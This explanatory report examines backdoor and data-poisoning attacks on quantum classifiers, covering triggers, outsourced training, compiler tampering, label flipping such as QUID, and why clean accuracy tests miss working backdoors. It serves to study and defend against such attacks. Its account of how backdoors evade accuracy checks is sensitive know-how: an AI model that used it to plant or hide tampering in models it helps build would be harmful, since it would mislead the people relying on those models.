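# Detecting backdoors and poisoned training data in quantum machine learning

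## What are quantum classifiers, backdoors and poisoned training?

Quantum machine learning runs part of a model on a quantum computer or on an ordinary computer that simulates one. Much of the work on its security concerns quantum classifiers, often called quantum neural networks (QNNs). A quantum classifier encodes an input, such as a small image, in the state of a few quantum bits, passes that state through a circuit with adjustable settings, and measures the result to predict a class. Like any classifier that learns from examples, it can go wrong if somebody tampers with the examples, the training or the finished circuit. Tampering may make its answers worse overall or leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that produces an attacker's chosen answer when a particular pattern appears in the input and ordinary answers otherwise. Researchers who study detection look for ways that someone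 who receives or runs such a model could discover the tampering.

### One image, from pixels to prediction

*HarmQ* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a pipeline fairly typical of the field to images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first step shrinks each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 16 by 16, or from 784 values to 256, by merging neighbouring pixels, for instance by averaging them. This downsampling is necessary because qubits are scarce.

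A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$, where the amplitudes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are complex numbers with $|\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1$. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$, and destroys the original state. The joint state of $n$ qubits has one amplitude for each string of $n$ 0s and 1s, so it has $2^n$ amplitudes, or 256 for eight qubits.

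That is exactly the number of pixels in the reduced image. Amplitude encoding writes each pixel value into one amplitude,

$$|\psi(x)\rangle = \sum_i x_i\,|i\rangle,$$

after rescaling the values so that their squares add up to 1. (The rescaling throws away the overall brightness of the image.) Angle encoding instead uses each value as the rotation angle of a qubit of its own, which would take 256 qubits for the same picture. Models with angle encoding therefore work on far smaller inputs. Amplitude encoding has its own price, because preparing such a state on a real machine takes a complicated circuit. Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey with experiments of its own, got their best accuracy on MNIST from amplitude encoding, 92.6%, but those models collapsed under simulated noise, while shallow circuits with angle encoding held up much better.

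The trainable circuit comes next and consists of gates, which are reversible operations on one or more qubits. A rotation gate turns a single qubit by some angle. A controlled-NOT gate flips one qubit if another is 1, and can leave the two entangled, so that neither has a definite state of its own. One of the *HarmQ* circuits repeats the same layer 10, 20 or 50 times, with each layer made up of three kinds of rotation followed by a ring of controlled-NOT gates. If every qubit gets all three rotations, ten layers have 240 angles. These angles are the model's parameters, and an ordinary optimisation program adjusts them during training so that the predictions fit the labels.

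Finally, the machine measures the qubits. Measuring a qubit yields only a 0 or a 1, so the machine repeats the whole circuit and measurement many times. Each repetition is called a shot. The average over all shots, with each 0 counted as +1 and each 1 as −1, estimates the qubit's expectation value, a number between −1 and 1. If a qubit comes out as 0 in 750 of 1,000 shots, the estimate is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03 from chance alone. A simulator can calculate the expectation value exactly, without sampling. A classical step then converts these values into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

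Taking one average per qubit reduces an eight-qubit state with 256 amplitudes to eight numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* that this step can discard correlations between qubits, making them unavailable to a defender who sees only the measured outputs.

Real machines add noise. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) gives typical qubit error rates of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 trillion or better for classical hardware. A circuit with ten layers of eight controlled-NOT gates has 80 such gates. If each gate failed 1 time in 100, fewer than half of all runs would finish without an error.

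Before a quantum circuit runs on hardware, a compiler rewrites it into gates that the particular machine supports. Approximate compilation also allows small deviations from the original circuit to reduce the number of gates. Every model that runs on hardware therefore has two versions, the original circuit and the compiled one, and checking one does not automatically check the other.

Some systems, called hybrid models, put ordinary neural network layers in front of the quantum circuit, for example to condense a large image into a handful of numbers. Since these models have a large classical part, a backdoor in one may have little to do with quantum computing. Many authors use "hybrid" more loosely, for any quantum circuit with a classical optimiser, which would include nearly every model in this literature.

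### Poisoned examples and planted triggers

Poisoning means tampering with the labels in training data, the inputs, or both. In the textbook case, which goes back to BadNets, a 2017 attack on ordinary image classifiers, an attacker adds a small white triangle to the bottom right corner of some training digits and labels them all "6". The trained model still classifies an ordinary 3 correctly, but it classifies a 3 with the triangle as a 6. The triangle is the trigger and 6 is the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of tampered examples, which some papers measure against the whole training set and others against part of it. *Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* (Jiang and Chen, 2026), a survey, gives 5% to 10% as the rate that attacks of this type on quantum classifiers usually require.

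Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, usually from other classes, that the model assigns to the target class. Suppose a tester has 1,000 digits, 100 of each kind, and the model classifies 930 correctly, for a clean accuracy of 93%. The tester then adds the triangle to the 900 digits that are not 6s, and the model classifies 890 of them as 6s, so the attack success rate is just under 99%. The two rates come from different inputs, so both can be high.

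Leaving out the real 6s matters because a 6 with a triangle that is classified as "6" is no evidence of a backdoor. Jiang and Chen's definition includes every triggered run that gives the attacker's outcome, so an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 25% on a balanced task with four classes.

The same attack can also have very different success rates in different experiments. Jiang and Chen's survey lists a 2025 attack by Zhao and colleagues at over 98% with 5% of the data poisoned. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack for comparison in *HarmQ*, it reached 3.4% on the digits, and the classic small patch reached 2.77%. They attribute the low rates to downsampling, which blurs small marks, and to shallow quantum circuits, which mostly learn smooth patterns. A smooth pattern spread over the whole image did succeed more than 98% of the time. Downsampling from 28 pixels to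 16 merges fewer than two pixels in each direction, so the second reason may matter more. The triangle is a good illustration, but it is probably a poor model of what a defender of a quantum classifier should expect to find.

The crudest form of poisoning plants no trigger and aims to make the model worse at everything, for instance by mislabelling digits at random. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning in its guide to attacks on machine learning. It notes that the damage usually shows in standard performance figures and that the attack may require a large share of bad examples. A more selective attacker targets one class or a few chosen inputs, say by relabelling some 4s as 9s, and leaves the other digits alone. *Entangled Threats* (Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025), a study of how attacks on quantum machine learning unfold in stages, makes much the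 same distinctions between damage to the whole model, damage to particular pairs of classes, and misclassification that occurs only when the attacker's mark is present.

According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. An attacker who planted the triangle in the training data must still get a digit with a triangle into the finished model's inputs, where a defender who watches them has a chance to notice it.

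### Where the tampering can enter

The attacker with the least access only supplies training data. In the *HarmQ* experiments, this attacker adds altered examples to a dataset that someone else uses, without knowing the encoding or the circuit's depth or gates. The victim still runs the training and can inspect everything that went into it.

In the other 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the customer outsources training, and the attacker is the company that trains the model. The company picks the poisoned examples, runs the optimisation and returns a classifier that behaves normally on clean validation data. The circuit has exactly the gates the customer ordered, and the backdoor is in the trained angles, so comparing the delivered circuit with the order would not reveal it.

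An attacker can also tamper with the circuit itself by adding gates. Large quantum circuits are hard to train from scratch, partly because noise can flatten the signal the optimiser uses to adjust the angles. Practitioners therefore often start from a published design or from parameters that somebody has already trained, which gives attackers an opportunity. Jiang and Chen regard pretrained circuits as the strongest threat, since the supplier controls the design, the training and the compilation.

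The remaining route for an attack is the compiler, which runs after the user has designed and perhaps checked the circuit. A malicious compiler can add behaviour that the original circuit does not have.

### What the defender may hold

Which checks are possible depends on what the defender has in hand, and this varies as much as the attacks do.

| The defender holds | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
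|---|---|---|
| Clean test data and the right to query the model | Measuring clean accuracy; searching for a pattern that pushes many inputs into one class | Almost every user |
| The training set | Looking for examples that stand apart from the rest of their class | Anyone who trains the model, even on bought data |
| The stream of incoming inputs | Comparing the measured outputs of new inputs with those of known clean ones | The operator of a model in use |
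| The parameters | Retraining on clean data; simulating the model, if it is small | The buyer of a model, but not a customer who can only send queries |
| The circuit before compilation | Looking for gates that have no business there | The designer, or the user of a published circuit |
| The circuit after compilation | Comparing it with the version before | A user who compiles locally, or whose platform returns the result |

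Some checks need two of these at once. Debus and colleagues note that tools for testing whether two circuits are equivalent help against compiler tampering only if users control the compilation. Someone who has both the parameters and the circuit of an eight-qubit model can calculate all 256 amplitudes on an ordinary laptop and so see the full state, which measurement would destroy. Each further qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so this becomes impractical long before a hundred qubits.

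Jiang and Chen argue that defences should work for the defender in the weakest position, who received a finished model from someone else and can do little more than run it and inspect it to a limited degree. That requirement is reasonable for a general guarantee, but it would rule out screening the training data, which is the obvious tool for someone who trained their own model on data of doubtful origin.

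### How practical is the threat in 2026?

Outside users can already access quantum computers. IBM offers machines with more than 100 qubits through its cloud and advertises over 300 clients and partners, though that figure covers every use of the machines. In August 2026 Oracle was planning to offer cloud access to Helios, Quantinuum's quantum computer, for work that combines it with AI (Swain, 2026, *Oracle set to bring quantum computing to OCI for hybrid AI workloads*). The LUMI AI Factory, a European computing facility, opened its first services for quantum and hybrid workloads in October. There seems to be no public count of how many customers train classifiers on these services.

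Probably few quantum classifiers are in actual use. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which has commissioned several studies of the subject, states on its *Quantum Machine Learning* page, last updated in 2025, that the technology has no practical relevance yet. There appears to be no documented case of a poisoned or backdoored quantum classifier in actual use, and the attacks that Debus and colleagues catalogue are research demonstrations.

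Researchers disagree about which attacker to worry about. *HarmQ* describes poisoned training data as the only realistic threat, because customers of quantum clouds can supply data and choose settings but cannot touch the circuits. The paper on outsourced training, by largely the same team in the same year, describes a malicious trainer as a natural match for many practical workflows, while Jiang and Chen call the threat from pretrained circuits the "most realistic". All three judgements rest on plausible accounts of how people will work with quantum models, not on data about how they do. The case for outsourcing starts from the cost of quantum hardware, but a classifier with eight qubits, the size *HarmQ* tests, can be trained on a laptop without any quantum hardware. The argument is stronger for models too large to simulate, but hardly anyone has yet tested an attack or a defence on them.

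## Why can clean accuracy look normal while a backdoor works?

Someone who receives a quantum classifier will usually test it on held-out images and compare its accuracy with what the supplier promised. Ordinary held-out images don't contain the trigger, so this test measures clean accuracy but not the attack success rate.

### A test set without triggers

Let $C$ be the clean accuracy, $S$ the attack success rate and $q$ the share of test inputs that carry the trigger. The tester then observes an accuracy of about

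$$A(q) \approx (1-q)\,C + q\,(1-S).$$

The first term covers ordinary inputs, which the model classifies correctly at its usual rate, $C$. The second covers triggered inputs. If these come from outside the target class, each one the model assigns to that class is a mistake, so it can classify at most a share $1-S$ of them correctly. At $q = 0$ the second term is zero, so the tester measures an accuracy of $C$ whether the backdoor works 3% of the time or always.

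One of the ten-layer circuits that Zhang and colleagues attacked in *HarmQ* had a clean accuracy of 92.37% and an attack success rate of 99.62%. With no triggered images, and then with one in a thousand, the formula gives

$$A(0) = 0.9237, \qquad A(0.001) = 0.999 \times 0.9237 + 0.001 \times 0.0038 \approx 0.9228.$$

One triggered image in every thousand lowers accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. In a test set of 10,000 images, that means about nine extra errors on top of roughly 760 ordinary ones, and the number of ordinary errors varies by about 27 from chance alone.

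A larger clean test set does not help, because it only measures $C$ more precisely. With a million clean images, the tester would know that the accuracy is 92.37% to within about 0.05 of a point, but the test would still not measure $S$. More images can help if some of them carry the trigger, but if only one in a thousand does, it takes about 330,000 images for the fall in accuracy to reach two standard errors. The tester would also need to know the exact accuracy without triggers for comparison. A set of that size would contain about 330 triggered images, and a tester who could pick out ten of them would already have enough to see the backdoor.

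Zhang and colleagues also trained the same circuit on digits poisoned in two ways. With a small patch as the trigger, clean accuracy was 92.63% and the attack success rate was 2.77%. With their own trigger, a smooth wave of brightness across the image, clean accuracy was 92.75% and the attack success rate was 99.93%. A buyer who picked the model with the higher clean accuracy would have taken the one with the working backdoor, although the 0.12-point difference is meaningless.

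Even a tester who has a triggered input may learn little from accuracy. In their paper on outsourced training, Zhang and colleagues describe Q-DIBA, an attack in which a small classical network makes a different trigger for every image. When they put a trigger made for one image onto another, a ten-layer model still classified 93.39% of the images correctly, compared with 93.19% for images with no trigger. A tester who copied a suspicious mark from one captured image onto the whole test set would therefore see an ordinary score. In the formula, $q$ counts only inputs whose trigger works on them.

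### What the backdoor costs in clean accuracy

A backdoored model has to learn two tasks with the same parameters, which are the circuit's angles. Jiang and Chen write the training objective as the loss (a measure of error that training tries to reduce) on the ordinary task plus a weight $\lambda$ times the loss on the attacker's task. Clean accuracy falls if the tasks require different values for the same few angles, but the circuit can do both tasks well if it can separate triggered inputs from the rest.

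Zhang and colleagues looked for such a separation in *HarmQ*. Because they simulated the circuits, they could compare the full quantum states just before measurement, using the distance

$$d(\psi_i,\psi_j) = \sqrt{1-|\langle\psi_i|\psi_j\rangle|^2},$$

which is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a measurement can tell apart perfectly. Images with the smooth wave formed a cluster of their own, away from the four clean classes. Images with the small patch were spread among the clean ones. A separate cluster lets the circuit send triggered images to the target class without moving the boundaries between ordinary digits very much.

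The reported cost in clean accuracy still varies a good deal, even between circuits in the same paper:

| Attack and circuit, on MNIST digits | Clean model | Backdoored model | Change in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmQ, 10 layers | 92.92% | 92.37% | −0.55 | 99.62% |
| HarmQ, 20 layers | 96.43% | 93.33% | −3.10 | 99.46% |
| Q-DIBA, 10 layers | 95.92% | 93.19% | −2.73 | 96.21% |
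| Q-DIBA, 30 layers of a slightly different design | 98.76% | 94.51% | −4.25 | 97.01% |

Cruder attacks have reduced clean accuracy more. *QTrojan* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared its circuit-level attack with a backdoor planted through poisoned data. According to the *QTrojan* slides, the poisoned data lowered clean accuracy from 98.25% to 91.56% on a task with two digits, with an attack success rate of 99.5%. On a task with four digits, clean accuracy fell from an already weak 58.6% to 43%.

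A better-designed attack lowers clean accuracy less. When Zhang and colleagues removed from Q-DIBA the part of the training that works on quantum states before measurement, clean accuracy on the digits dropped from 95.53% to 84.93%, and attack success from 98.57% to 66.08%. An attack that changes the circuit doesn't lower clean accuracy at all if the attacker can switch the change off. Nowmi and colleagues point out that QTrojan's circuit is identical to the clean one when the backdoor is disabled, so its clean accuracy must be the same.

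### Would a trusted reference model reveal the drop?

A loss of 4.25 points is large enough to notice, if the defender has something to compare it with. The natural comparison is a trusted model of the same design, trained on trusted data. MNIST has 4,157 test images of the digits 0 to 3. On a set of that size, the standard error of the difference between a model at 98.76% and one at 94.51% is about 0.4 points, so chance in the choice of test images would practically never produce such a gap. The 0.55 points lost in the ten-layer HarmQ circuit are about one standard error. (Testing both models on the same images gives a somewhat sharper comparison, since only the images on which they disagree matter.)

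Variation between training runs is a bigger difficulty than sampling error. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs without a backdoor end with different accuracies even on the same data. *HarmQ* reports six clean accuracies, in different tables, for what appears to be the same ten-layer circuit with the same trigger, and these range from 92.31% to 92.93%. That 0.62-point spread, a rough measure of the variation between runs, is larger than the reported drop in accuracy from the backdoor, and the best of the six is slightly above the clean model's 92.92%.

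Other small circuits vary far more. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-qubit classifier to recognise malicious network traffic from five random starting points. The mean accuracy was 85.5% (standard deviation 8 points), but every run ended near either 92% or 75%. *Where Does a Variational Quantum Classifier Lose Accuracy?* (2026) reports on another four-qubit detector of cyberattacks. Over five runs, it averaged 85.6% on test data like its training data (standard deviation 2.9 points) and 70.4% on a separate test set (standard deviation 5.9 points). The score on the separate set was 6.1 points below an earlier published run of the same circuit, and a statistical test could not distinguish that gap from ordinary variation. A defender who compares a suspect model with a single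 reference model of this kind could easily see a four-point gap, in either direction, even if neither model had been tampered with.

The Q-DIBA losses in clean accuracy are also doubtful because some of the clean baselines are probably not fresh measurements. Of the 18 clean accuracies in that paper, 16 either equal the figure in the corresponding row of *HarmQ* or differ from it by a whole number of percentage points. This holds even in rows where one paper lists circuits with 50 layers and the other circuits with 30, including the row with the 98.76% in the table above. Independent training runs would hardly ever produce such a pattern. Measured against the 92.92% that *HarmQ* gives for its ten-layer clean model, the ten-layer Q-DIBA model would show a gain of 0.27 points instead of a loss of 2.73. *HarmQ* also has a row in which the backdoor appears to raise clean accuracy from 95.18%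 to 99.31%, which looks like a misprint.

In the outsourced training that Q-DIBA assumes, the customer has no trusted model of the same design for comparison, since a customer who had one would have little reason to order another. The customer sees an accuracy of 94.51%, which is respectable for a small quantum classifier. A customer able to do some training could train five or ten reference models from different starting points and compare their accuracy with the delivered model's. If the delivered model scored well below all of them, the customer would have reason to question the supplier, though shorter training or poorer data could also explain the gap. A score within the reference models' range would not be evidence against a backdoor.

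### Accuracy on real machines

Hardware adds another source of variation, and a few years ago it could exceed all the others. *QDoor* (2023), which proposes an attack through approximate compilation, also tested clean models. One was an eight-qubit circuit for distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, which reached 99.5% accuracy before compilation. The compiled circuit scored 94.2% on IBM's Melbourne machine and 56.3% on the noisier Cambridge machine, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 92.9% for Melbourne and 83.6% for Cambridge, 27 points higher, for what seems to be the same task, circuit and compilation setting.

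Machines have improved since. *QDoor* gives an error rate of 1.8% for each two-qubit gate, and one of its circuits needed 32 such gates after exact compilation. At that rate, about 56% of runs would finish without a two-qubit error. On IBM Fez, the 156-qubit processor that Ajmal and colleagues used in 2026, two-qubit gates typically have an error rate of around 0.1%. Their compiled circuits had between 27 and 42 of these gates, so at least 95% of runs would finish without a two-qubit error.

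The results on Fez were therefore close to simulation. On the same 50 samples, the clean model scored 92.0% on the machine and 90.0% in the simulator, and the two gave the same label for 94% of them. With only 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the hardware score runs from 81% to 97%, so the experiment rules out a collapse like the one on Cambridge but was too small to detect a loss of half a point, or even four points.

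To detect a half-point difference between two models with accuracy near 92%, with a margin of two standard errors, a tester would need about 23,500 images per model, more than twice the size of the MNIST test set. At 1,024 shots per image, as on Fez, each model's circuit would have to run about 24 million times. Ajmal and colleagues submitted the clean and tampered models in a single batch so that both ran under the same calibration of the machine, a precaution that any such comparison needs.

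Noise may also weaken a model while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Ajmal and colleagues simulated random errors after every gate, at rates up to 5%, and mean accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%. Their classifier decides by the sign of one qubit's average, and this noise pulls the average towards zero without changing its sign. Among correctly classified attack samples, the average's typical distance from zero shrank from 0.54 to 0.06. With 1,024 shots the standard error of the average is about 0.03, so many of those predictions would be close to random on a real machine. Accuracy from an exact simulation can therefore make the model look steadier than it would be in use.

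Noise would affect larger circuits more. Nowmi and colleagues found that under simulated noise, circuits with angle encoding become less accurate as they get deeper, even without an attack. The ten-layer HarmQ circuit has 80 controlled-NOT gates before compilation, and preparing 256 amplitudes by a standard method adds roughly 250 more. At an error rate of 0.1% per gate, more than a quarter of runs would contain at least one error. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues use only simulation, so it is unknown how much of the clean accuracy or the attack success would remain on a machine like Fez.

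### Do simple triggers take hold at all?

The discussion so far assumes that the backdoor works, but published findings conflict on whether it does with the simplest triggers, such as a small bright patch.

Zhang and colleagues report a 2.77% success rate for the patch, but their clean circuit misclassified about 7% of images in a task with four classes. If those errors were spread evenly across the three wrong classes, about 2.4% of the other digits would end up in any given class without a trigger. The patch's success rate is close to that, so it seems to have created no backdoor, not even a weak one.

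Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *QSentry*, report the opposite. They trained an eight-qubit classifier to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 and poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data, using patches and other triggers. They say the attacks were effective and that success rates rose quickly with the poisoning rate before leveling off, but they show these rates only in a graph. Clean accuracy fell slightly at 1% poisoning and further at 5% and 10%.

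| Study | Task | Simple trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four digits, 256 pixels, 8 qubits | Small patch | 2.77% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two digits, 256 pixels, 8 qubits | Patch | High, shown only in a graph |
| *QTrojan* | Two digits; four digits | Trigger in poisoned data | 99.5%; 68.75% |
| *QDoor* | Two digits, 8 input values, 8 qubits | One qubit | 100% before compilation |

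Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "simple". *QDoor* reduces each image to eight values, one per qubit, so a trigger on one qubit takes up an eighth of the input, a much larger share than a few pixels out of 256.

*HarmQ* does not state its poisoning rate, so a low rate may partly explain why the patch failed there. The number of classes may matter too, because with two classes a trigger has to push images across only one boundary, while with four it has to make the model assign three different digits to the same class.

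### Why a patch might fail

Zhang and colleagues blame the failure of patches on downsampling and on shallow circuits' preference for smooth patterns. Downsampling cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also reduced their images to 16 by 16 pixels, used amplitude encoding on eight qubits, and still reported working patches.

The argument about smoothness starts from a known result on circuits in which an input value $x$ enters as a rotation angle. The output of such a circuit is a sum of waves,

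$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_{\omega} c_\omega(\theta)\, e^{i\omega x},$$

and the way the circuit encodes the input limits the frequencies $\omega$ that can occur. Zhang and colleagues take the number of layers as the limit and conclude that shallow circuits can learn only slowly varying triggers. There are two gaps in this. Their own circuits encode the image once, as amplitudes, and the measured outputs are then quadratic functions of the rescaled pixel values, to which the theorem about rotation angles does not directly apply. Frequency also has two meanings here. In the formula it describes how fast the output varies as one input value changes, while in the trigger it describes how fast brightness varies from one part of the image to another. Shallow circuits may well find smooth patterns easier to learn, but the formula does not prove it.

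The strength of the trigger is another possible explanation. A trainable circuit is reversible, so it cannot move two quantum states further apart than they were after encoding. If a patch on a blank part of the image makes up a share $s$ of the total squared pixel values, adding it can change the average measured value of any qubit by at most $2\sqrt{s}$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a rough estimate for the sum of squares in a downsampled digit is 25. Three fully bright pixels then give $s = 3/28$ and a maximum change of about 0.65, on a scale from −1 to 1. A change that large would be enough to alter many predictions, so this limit does not rule out a small patch, although training may fail to find a circuit that responds to it.

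On the same scale, the squared values of the HarmQ wave add up to 32, more than those of the digit itself. *HarmQ* therefore compares a weak, local mark with a strong one that covers the whole image. Zhang and colleagues varied the wave's frequency only between half a cycle and five cycles over the image, and the wave worked more than 99% of the time at every frequency they tried. They report no test of a rapidly varying pattern of the same strength, which would have shown whether smoothness matters.

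If the Q-DIBA figures are right, a trigger's strength doesn't decide whether it works either. Those triggers change each pixel by at most 2% of the image's brightness range, so by the same reasoning they can change any qubit's average by at most about 0.13. For a change that small to redirect 96% of images, almost all of them would have to lie close to a boundary between classes. That is possible but would be surprising in a model with clean accuracy above 93%, and the paper does not discuss it.

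In hybrid models, the trigger has to pass through classical layers before it reaches the quantum circuit. *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024) was, by its own account, the first systematic study of backdoors in such models, and Jiang and Chen summarise the result as high attack success with minimal loss. Whether a hybrid model learns a simple trigger probably depends on which layers the poisoned data can change. Classical layers that train on the poisoned images can learn to detect a patch and pass on a clear signal. Layers that come from a clean model and stay frozen were never trained to detect the patch and may discard it when they condense the image to a few numbers. The quantum circuit would then receive nearly the same numbers with and without the trigger, so it could learn little about the trigger. Keeping trusted classical layers frozen may therefore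 be an easy precaution when training on data of doubtful origin. A trigger that resembles ordinary image features might still get through, and the attacks on purely quantum classifiers show that a backdoor does not need classical layers.

Noise and compilation can also undo a simple backdoor after training. On the task with two digits, the one-qubit trigger in *QDoor* worked every time before compilation. After approximate compilation, it still worked every time on Melbourne but only 30.8% of the time on Cambridge. On a task with two kinds of clothing, its success rate fell from 79.3% before compilation to 22.9% on Melbourne and 0% on Cambridge. A buyer with a noisy machine might therefore never be affected by a backdoor in their model, but the backdoor could work again if they ran the same model on a better machine.

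### Testing a detector on a backdoor that never formed

Many detection papers use the small patch as a standard test case, so it matters whether the patch worked in the models they tested. Suppose a researcher trains ten classifiers on data with patches, and each has an attack success rate of 3%, about what ordinary mistakes would produce. A method that searches each model for a trigger and finds nothing would be scored as missing ten backdoors, even though it was right each time. A method that flags all ten would get a perfect score, although it must have detected something other than a working backdoor, perhaps a slight difference in accuracy between models trained on clean data and those trained on tampered data.

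Screening the training data can find mislabelled images with patches whether or not the model learned from them. This detects poisoning, but it doesn't show that the method could detect the examples behind a working backdoor, which the model may process quite differently. The Q-DIBA paper, for instance, counts the patch among the triggers that a screening method can expose, but reports a 2.77% success rate for the patch as an attack.

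Wang and colleagues make the same demand. Before testing *QSentry*, they measured whether their attacks worked, arguing that results against an ineffective attack are unconvincing. The most useful figure in such studies is the attack success rate on the exact model the detector examined, in the same compiled or uncompiled version. It should be reported alongside the rate at which a clean model assigns the same triggered inputs to the target class. If a clean model already does so for 2.4% of them, an attack success rate of 2.77% does not indicate a working backdoor.

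## Does poisoning without a trigger show up in the accuracy?

An attacker who poisons the training data without planting a trigger wants the model to make more mistakes, so accuracy should be a better warning sign here than it is for backdoors. How reliable it is depends on which labels the attacker changes and how closely the model fits its training data.

### Three ways to spoil the data

Random label flipping gives some examples a wrong label picked by chance. Suppose a task has $K$ equally common classes and the attacker flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Within any class, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples keep the right label, and each wrong label goes to a share $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The right label remains the most common one as long as

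$$\varepsilon < \frac{K-1}{K},$$

which is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten. With ten classes and half of all labels flipped, the right label is still nine times as common as any particular wrong one. A model that learns only the broad pattern of each class can therefore stay accurate, while a model flexible enough to memorise single examples will learn the mistakes as well.

In targeted label flipping, the mislabeled examples of a class all get the same wrong label. If an attacker relabels 4s as 9s, the right label loses its majority among the 4s once half of them are relabeled, however many classes there are. Accuracy on the 4s should fall, with little change on the other digits.

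Feature corruption damages the inputs but not the labels. Random noise resembles no real image, so a model can learn it or not without moving the boundaries between real digits. Accuracy should suffer mainly when few intact examples remain. Chen and Zhang (2025) found roughly this pattern when they replaced whole inputs with random numbers in *Superior resilience to poisoning and amenability to unlearning in quantum machine learning*. On handwritten digits, a quantum and a classical model both tolerated moderate corruption rates. On a physics task with about 200 training examples, the classical model deteriorated once more than 80% of the inputs were random, while the quantum model hardly changed.

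### QUID, an attack that picks its wrong labels

*Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2024) introduces QUID (quantum indiscriminate data poisoning). The attacker works inside a quantum cloud and sees the training data and the encoding circuit, but not necessarily the trainable circuit. The attacker compares encoded quantum states and gives each chosen example the label of the class it resembles least. Most poisoned examples of a class are therefore likely to get the same wrong label.

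Kundu and Ghosh reduced each image from four datasets to eight numbers and kept four classes per dataset. They trained four-qubit classifiers on 700 examples and tested them on 300 more, all in simulation. The table gives test accuracy for three of the datasets under strong noise, with a 5% error probability after each gate.

| Labels changed | Digits: random / QUID | Clothing: random / QUID | Letters: random / QUID |
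|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| 10% | 93.0% / 92.6% | 86.3% / 82.9% | 83.3% / 81.6% |
| 30% | 92.3% / 82.3% | 87.0% / 76.3% | 81.3% / 61.3% |
| 50% | 89.9% / 31.6% | 82.9% / 7.9% | 75.6% / 12.6% |
| 70% | 53.3% / 1.0% | 75.3% / 0.7% | 38.9% / 2.0% |

At 10%, QUID cost the digit model two extra errors in 300 images. The accuracy loss of "up to 92%" in the paper's abstract matches the digits at a poisoning rate of 70%. Guessing would give 25% on these tasks, so a model that scores 1% has learned to tell the classes apart and attached the wrong names to them. (For the fourth collection, Japanese characters, the paper gives 27.3% accuracy at a 10% rate, the same as at 50% and far below the 70.6% at 30%. It is probably a misprint.)

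Without noise, flipping half the labels at random lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points across the four collections, and QUID lowered it by 44 to 59. With noise modelled on two IBM machines, QUID at the same rate lowered the digit model's accuracy from 83.1% to about 10%. Kundu and Ghosh conclude that noise makes the attack more effective, but their noisy runs also used a different training method, so noise may not be the only cause. When they also replaced the poisoned inputs with random numbers, the attack became weaker on all four collections. On clothing, accuracy was 47.6% instead of 1.3%, which fits the idea that inputs that don't resemble real data do little harm.

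Nowmi and colleagues reran QUID on all ten digits and got a much larger effect at low poisoning rates. With 10% of labels poisoned and no noise, their models kept only 56% to 80% of their clean accuracy. Their best model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to about 62%. They compared each example with precomputed class averages instead of other single examples, and they used more classes, but neither change obviously explains such a loss. Perhaps one digit is the least similar to most of the others. Nearly all the wrong labels would then be that digit, almost doubling its share of the training set, and an uncertain model might start to predict it too often. Per-class results would show whether this happened.

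In their tests, noise weakened QUID for amplitude encoding, so they also disagree with Kundu and Ghosh about its effect. But the amplitude-encoded models scored below 19% on the digits under noise before any attack, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### Half the labels wrong, and most of the accuracy left

In a separate experiment on the ten digits and a 23-class collection of Android malware, Nowmi and colleagues flipped half of the training labels without using QUID's method to choose them. A classical network kept about half of its clean accuracy on both datasets. Eleven of twelve quantum results without noise were above 90% of the clean accuracy, and the other was 79%.

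Nowmi and colleagues attribute this to the quantum models' reduced inputs rather than to quantum physics. They argue that cutting each example to nine numbers for angle encoding, or 512 for amplitude encoding, removed much of the detail through which wrong labels do harm. Many of the quantum models also had less accuracy to lose. A two-layer circuit, for example, reached 66% on the digits, compared with 96.6% for the classical network.

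Neither reason works well for their most accurate model, a 50-layer circuit with amplitude encoding. It started at 92.6% accuracy and kept 97% of that, and 512 well-chosen numbers preserve nearly all the variation in a digit of 784 pixels. The circuit's limited number of parameters may be a better explanation. If each qubit has three trainable rotations and one controlled rotation per layer, the circuit has 1,800 angles. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so 30,000 labels were wrong, far too many for 1,800 angles to memorise. The classical network scored about 48% on the digits, roughly what a model would get by copying the label of the most similar training image.

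Relative accuracy can also be misleading. Under noise, one poisoned malware classifier reached 333% of the clean model's accuracy, but the clean model scored only 4.9%, close to guessing among 23 classes.

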